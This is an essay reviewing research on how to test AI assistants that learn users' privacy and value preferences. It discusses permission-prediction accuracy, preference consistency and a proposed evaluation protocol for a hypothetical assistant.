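*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used held-out choices. The researchers asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by telling it which of their data it could pass to which tools, in areas such as travel, health and finance. A language model then predicted each person's other answers from their earlier ones and from the answers of similar people. The researchers divided the questions into five parts and tested the system on each part after it had learned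 from the other four.

The system matched 85.1 per cent of the answers. It predicts answers directly, without a list of values or priorities, so it is the kind of baseline a value model would have to beat.

The 85.1 per cent can be compared with the 69.3 per cent that a program would match by always saying yes, since people allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests. When the system had none of a person's earlier answers and used only details such as age, education and attitudes to privacy, it matched 66.9 per cent, which is worse than always saying yes. With answers to between one and four earlier questions, it matched 77.7 per cent.

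Accuracy alone is misleading here, because a wrongly shared passport number and a needless refusal count as equal mistakes. Always saying yes would share data against the person's wishes 2,319 times, compared with about 350 times for the full system. The version without earlier answers is less accurate, but it would still block about 70 per cent of the unwanted requests.

Accuracy also varied widely between people. The system was right every time for 12.7 per cent of users, but averaged only 69.7 per cent accuracy for the least predictable fifth. It was right only 49.0 per cent of the time for one person, who usually shared data about travel, health and their smart home, but refused when the subject was finance, shopping or their social life. Wu and colleagues suspect that the system learned a general willingness to share from some areas and wrongly applied it to others.

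The test was easier than daily life because the researchers kept only answers of "always share" or "never share". They also left out participants who had given such answers in fewer than five scenarios. The test therefore excluded answers like "it depends", even though a value model would be most useful for people who give them.

Choices in real life are better evidence than answers about an imaginary assistant. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) studied 131 people's decisions about which apps could use sensitive data on their phones. Their software used changes in context to predict 96.8 per cent of the decisions. Phones normally ask once, when an app first requests the data, and then reuse the answer. They report that this rule made four times as many errors, so it was already right about 87 per cent of the time.

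### Whether people accept a recommendation

Frank might agree with most of Gimli's predictions and still not want it to act on them. In their study of acceptance, Mosca and Such recruited 321 people and randomly assigned each to ELVIRA or one of three alternatives. The alternatives used only utility, only values or, like Facebook, only the uploader's wishes. Mosca and Such analysed the 233 people who passed all the attention checks.

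Participants saw six photos with descriptions and chose who should see each one. The software then invented conflicting preferences for two other people in the photo and recommended an audience. Participants said how likely they would be to accept the recommendation, and how likely they thought the others would be.

ELVIRA's recommendations did slightly better than those based only on utility (an effect size of 0.13) and those that followed the uploader (0.22). When participants guessed what the others would accept, the effects were 0.32 and 0.34. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. With 56 to 60 people in each group, effects of 0.13 and 0.22 would not be statistically significant if each person counted once. The analysis therefore probably treated each person's six answers as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

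Overall, acceptance of ELVIRA did not differ significantly from acceptance of the version that considered only values. ELVIRA did better among older people, people with less education, infrequent users of social media and those less concerned about privacy. But Mosca and Such looked at these groups after finding no overall difference, and the groups were small. Only about 40 participants were over 45, or roughly ten for each system. When several groups this small are compared, a difference can easily appear by chance.

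People were much more satisfied with ELVIRA's output than with the other systems' output, probably because ELVIRA explained itself. Good explanations are useful, but they complicate the test, because Frank may accept a bad post if Gimli explains it persuasively.

ELVIRA also did not have to work out what participants wanted, because they had just chosen an audience for the same photo. The study therefore tests how ELVIRA reaches a compromise, but provides little evidence on whether a value profile can predict a person's wishes. A simple addition would be to give some participants recommendations based on a stranger's value profile. If they accepted those just as often, their own profiles would be contributing nothing.

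### Judging what the system did

The strongest test is to let the system act for people and ask them what they think of its actions after they have lived with the results. This is stronger than asking whether they accept a recommendation about a photo of strangers, which has no consequences for them.

Research on phone permissions has come closest to this kind of test. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) studied how apps used people's data under realistic conditions, and treated a use as a privacy violation if it defied the person's expectations. For *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, the researchers put software that predicts permission decisions on the phones of 37 people, who used them as normal. They concluded from over five million data points and interviews at the end that the software made 75 per cent fewer errors than asking for permission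 once. But the software only decided which apps could see data, and didn't have to weigh privacy against friendship or recognition.

Most of the evidence about AI agents comes from what users choose to report. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analysed posts by people who use an agent called OpenClaw, and recorded which values they mentioned and how things turned out. The posts describe real actions with real consequences, but users can only write about what they noticed. If an agent told a restaurant about someone's illness without the user noticing, the incident would not appear in the data.

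A questionnaire could make later judgements easier to compare. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) develops one to measure how far people think a system shares their values. Its 601 participants judged scenes they watched or read, such as a medical robot that enforces health goals against its user's will. Nobody has shown that people would answer the same way about a system that had acted for them.

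Later judgements are worth collecting because other measures can miss what people care about. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), researchers tried to predict which of two AI partners people would choose. Objective measures of the collaboration predicted 62 per cent of choices, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People's own ratings of the partners predicted 81 to 84 per cent. Some of that gap is unsurprising, since a rating and a choice can express the same opinion, but the objective measures clearly left something out.

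### Why people say one thing and do another

Most of these tests used *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want. *Revealed preferences* are what their choices indicate. The two often differ on privacy. IESE Insight's *The contexts putting your privacy at risk* describes this "privacy paradox", in which most people say they care about privacy but their daily actions often suggest otherwise.

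People's choices sometimes only seem to contradict the values they state. Suppose Frank gives privacy a weight of 0.6 and pleasure 0.4. Telling his friends which café he is in reduces his privacy by 0.1 and increases his pleasure by 0.5, for a weighted total of 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14. The total is positive, so he shares his location. He can still truthfully say that privacy in general matters more to him, because this choice gives up only a small amount of it.

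People don't always choose what they would want if they understood the choice, such as when they accept a cookie banner without reading it. Someone who is tired or in a hurry may give away more personal information than they would after a moment's thought. An assistant that treated these actions as preferences would learn to expose busy people's information.

A deeper difficulty is that people may have no settled preference until someone asks. In an experiment published in 2013, Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that kept purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked purchases to their names. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it when offered a swap, but only about one in ten of those who started with the $12 card swapped it for the anonymous one.

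Both groups faced the same choice between $2 and anonymity. An assistant that watched only the first group would conclude that half of people value anonymity at more than $2, while one that watched only the second would conclude that a tenth do. The shoppers were choosing with real money, so the difference isn't a gap between what people say and what they do. They seem to have formed their preferences partly from the card they already held.

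In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest that people may be unaware of their value preferences until they have to act on them, and that reflection can either change a preference or make a hidden one explicit. If so, a test can change the preferences it measures. For example, Frank may become more careful about his location because Gimli keeps asking him about it.

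### Which preference should count

Economists often favour choices over statements as evidence of what people value, because choosing means giving something up. That is a good reason to use choices when estimating how much of one value a person would trade for another. Frank can say that every value matters enormously, but he still has to choose between posting and staying hidden.

The argument fails when the choice wasn't informed. If Frank posted to 500 people because he thought only his friends could see the post, his statement that he wants to keep strangers away is the better guide. A deliberate refusal should also count, even if he has given in under pressure before. Otherwise, an app could wear him down with repeated requests and then treat his giving in as his preference.

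People know more once they have seen how a decision turned out, but their later judgements have their own bias, because people tend to judge a decision by its result. Suppose Gimli tells Frank's friends where Frank is. Frank will probably approve if he has a wonderful evening, but not if someone he dislikes turns up, even though Gimli had the same information in both cases. People can also get used to others knowing where they are, and then approve of something they would once have refused.

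Gimli should therefore find out why the answers differ before deciding which to follow. If Frank didn't understand who would see a post, Gimli should explain and ask again. If his general statement and his specific choice are compatible, it should learn the exchange rate from the choice. If his answer depends on which option he already has, as the shoppers' did, there is no single weight to find, so Gimli should record a range and avoid actions that Frank can't undo.

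A test needs to collect more than one kind of answer. Researchers could ask Frank to judge a post before he learns how it turned out and again a week later. A model that matches the first judgement but not the second may have made a sensible decision that ended badly.

### How accurate a model could be

If Frank doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, researchers can't expect Gimli to agree with him every time. They can measure Frank's consistency by asking him the same questions twice, some time apart. The result gives them a ceiling for judging the model, though it is easy to misread.

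Suppose Frank answers the same yes-or-no questions about sharing twice and repeats 80 per cent of his answers. The best possible model would predict between 80 and 89 per cent of his answers correctly, depending on how his inconsistency is spread across the questions. The limit is 80 per cent if he always gives the same answer to 60 per cent of the questions and tosses a coin for the rest. But suppose he gives his usual answer to every question with probability 0.887. His two answers will then match 0.887² + 0.113² = 80 per cent of the time, while a model that always predicts his usual answer will be right 88.7 per cent of the time. The model does better because either of Frank's two answers can differ from his usual one, while its prediction has to match only one answer.

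Studies of other subjects suggest how consistent people are. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), participants' repeated answers across 17 tasks agreed by an average of 81.7 per cent. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 200 people answered twice, two weeks apart. They gave the same answer to 80 per cent of questions in a general social survey and 58 per cent of personality questions, and made the same choice in 53 per cent of economic games. A language model's simulations of the same people gave the same responses about 90 per cent of the time or more, so running a model twice does not show how predictable the person is.

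The ceiling matters most when people seem to disagree a lot. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) includes an analysis of how pleasant 55 people found 480 smells. After the researchers removed each person's average and each smell's average, 68 per cent of the variation remained. Much of this was not stable personal taste, because when people smelled the same thing again, the remaining part of their ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with the first time. Personal models did almost no better than a model of the average person.

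*When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) explains that a personal model can outperform a model of the average person only up to the limit set by the individual's own consistency. If the average user's answer predicts Frank's choices 78 per cent of the time and his consistency limits any model to 85 per cent, even a perfect profile can add only seven percentage points. Kayal and colleagues measured the consistency of people's values but didn't report repeating the conflicts, so it is hard to say how much better than 77.9 per cent a model could have done.

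### A protocol for testing Gimli

The test should start with simple baselines. In *Deriving Privacy Settings for Location Sharing* (2018), the model's predictions were 20 per cent more precise than a constant answer. For Gimli, the baselines should include always sharing, always refusing, repeating Frank's last answer, and copying what most users do in the same situation. The last is easy to underestimate. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) points out that a model can rank options well just by putting popular ones above unpopular ones, without learning anything about the individual. The comparison should also include a strong direct predictor, like the one Wu and colleagues built.

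Researchers should then test contexts that Gimli has never seen. Splitting questions at random isn't enough, because Gimli may have learned from one restaurant and face its test in another. They should remove whole contexts, such as every decision about hospitals, and see how well Gimli handles them. This is where a value model is supposed to have its advantage. In an invented set of results, the evidence for that advantage would look like this:

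| Prediction method | Familiar contexts | New contexts |
|---|---|---|
| What most users do | 74% | 70% |
| Direct prediction from Frank's past choices | **84%** | 71% |
| Value model with a stranger's profile | 75% | 70% |
| Value model with Frank's profile | 82% | **79%** |
| Ceiling from Frank's repeated answers | 86–92% | 84–91% |

The value model does slightly worse than direct prediction in familiar places but much better in new ones. This advantage disappears when the model uses a stranger's profile instead of Frank's, so it must come from the information in Frank's profile. If the two value-model rows were the same, the designers could delete everyone's profile without making the predictions worse.

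Researchers should also report results separately for each person, and distinguish unwanted posts from missed ones. This takes more questions than they usually ask. If Gimli gets 16 of Frank's 20 held-out choices right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 60 to over 90 per cent. Wu and colleagues had an average of 42 answers per person, which is enough to identify people the system serves very badly but not to rank everybody else.

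Researchers should also check effects and priorities separately, because mistakes in the two can cancel out. Suppose a typical post reduces Frank's privacy by 0.2, and privacy has a weight of 2. Gimli estimates a reduction of 0.4 and a weight of 1, so it gets the right total, 0.4, and predicts his posts perfectly. Then a clinic asks to share his records, which would reduce his privacy by 0.5 and increase his convenience by 0.7, with convenience weighted at 1. If Gimli now estimates the privacy loss correctly but still gives privacy a weight of 1, it calculates a net gain of 0.2 and agrees. With the correct weight of 2, Frank would have a net loss of 0.3.

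Researchers can catch this by asking Frank which of two posts exposes him more before asking which he would choose. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) describes a version of this check. People compared two sequences of actions by an AI agent and judged which did more for each of seven values. In a separate study, participants watched what the agent did and tried to infer how it ranked the values. The priorities belonged to invented characters, so participants couldn't say whether the agent had understood their own priorities.

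Preferences also need testing over time, and the dataset released with *HorizonBench* (2026) would help. People rated the same 52 preferences in seven surveys, two weeks apart, and forecast their own future ratings. Researchers could compare a model's forecasts with these self-forecasts, a demanding baseline that few studies include.

None of these recent studies follows the whole protocol. Wu and colleagues come closest on prediction, since they test on held-out questions and report results for individuals, but they don't model values. *Bridging Values and Behavior* checks values and behaviour separately, but not for the participants' own priorities.

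A field trial could combine these parts. For a few weeks, Gimli would choose each of Frank's posts using either the value model or the best simple alternative, selected at random, without telling Frank which. The trial would begin with posts that Frank could delete before many people saw them. Each evening, he would judge a few of Gimli's decisions, including some decisions not to post, because otherwise he would notice only the posts he disliked. Harold would also have to agree to the trial and judge any post that revealed where he was, since Frank's approval can't show whether Gimli treated Harold well.
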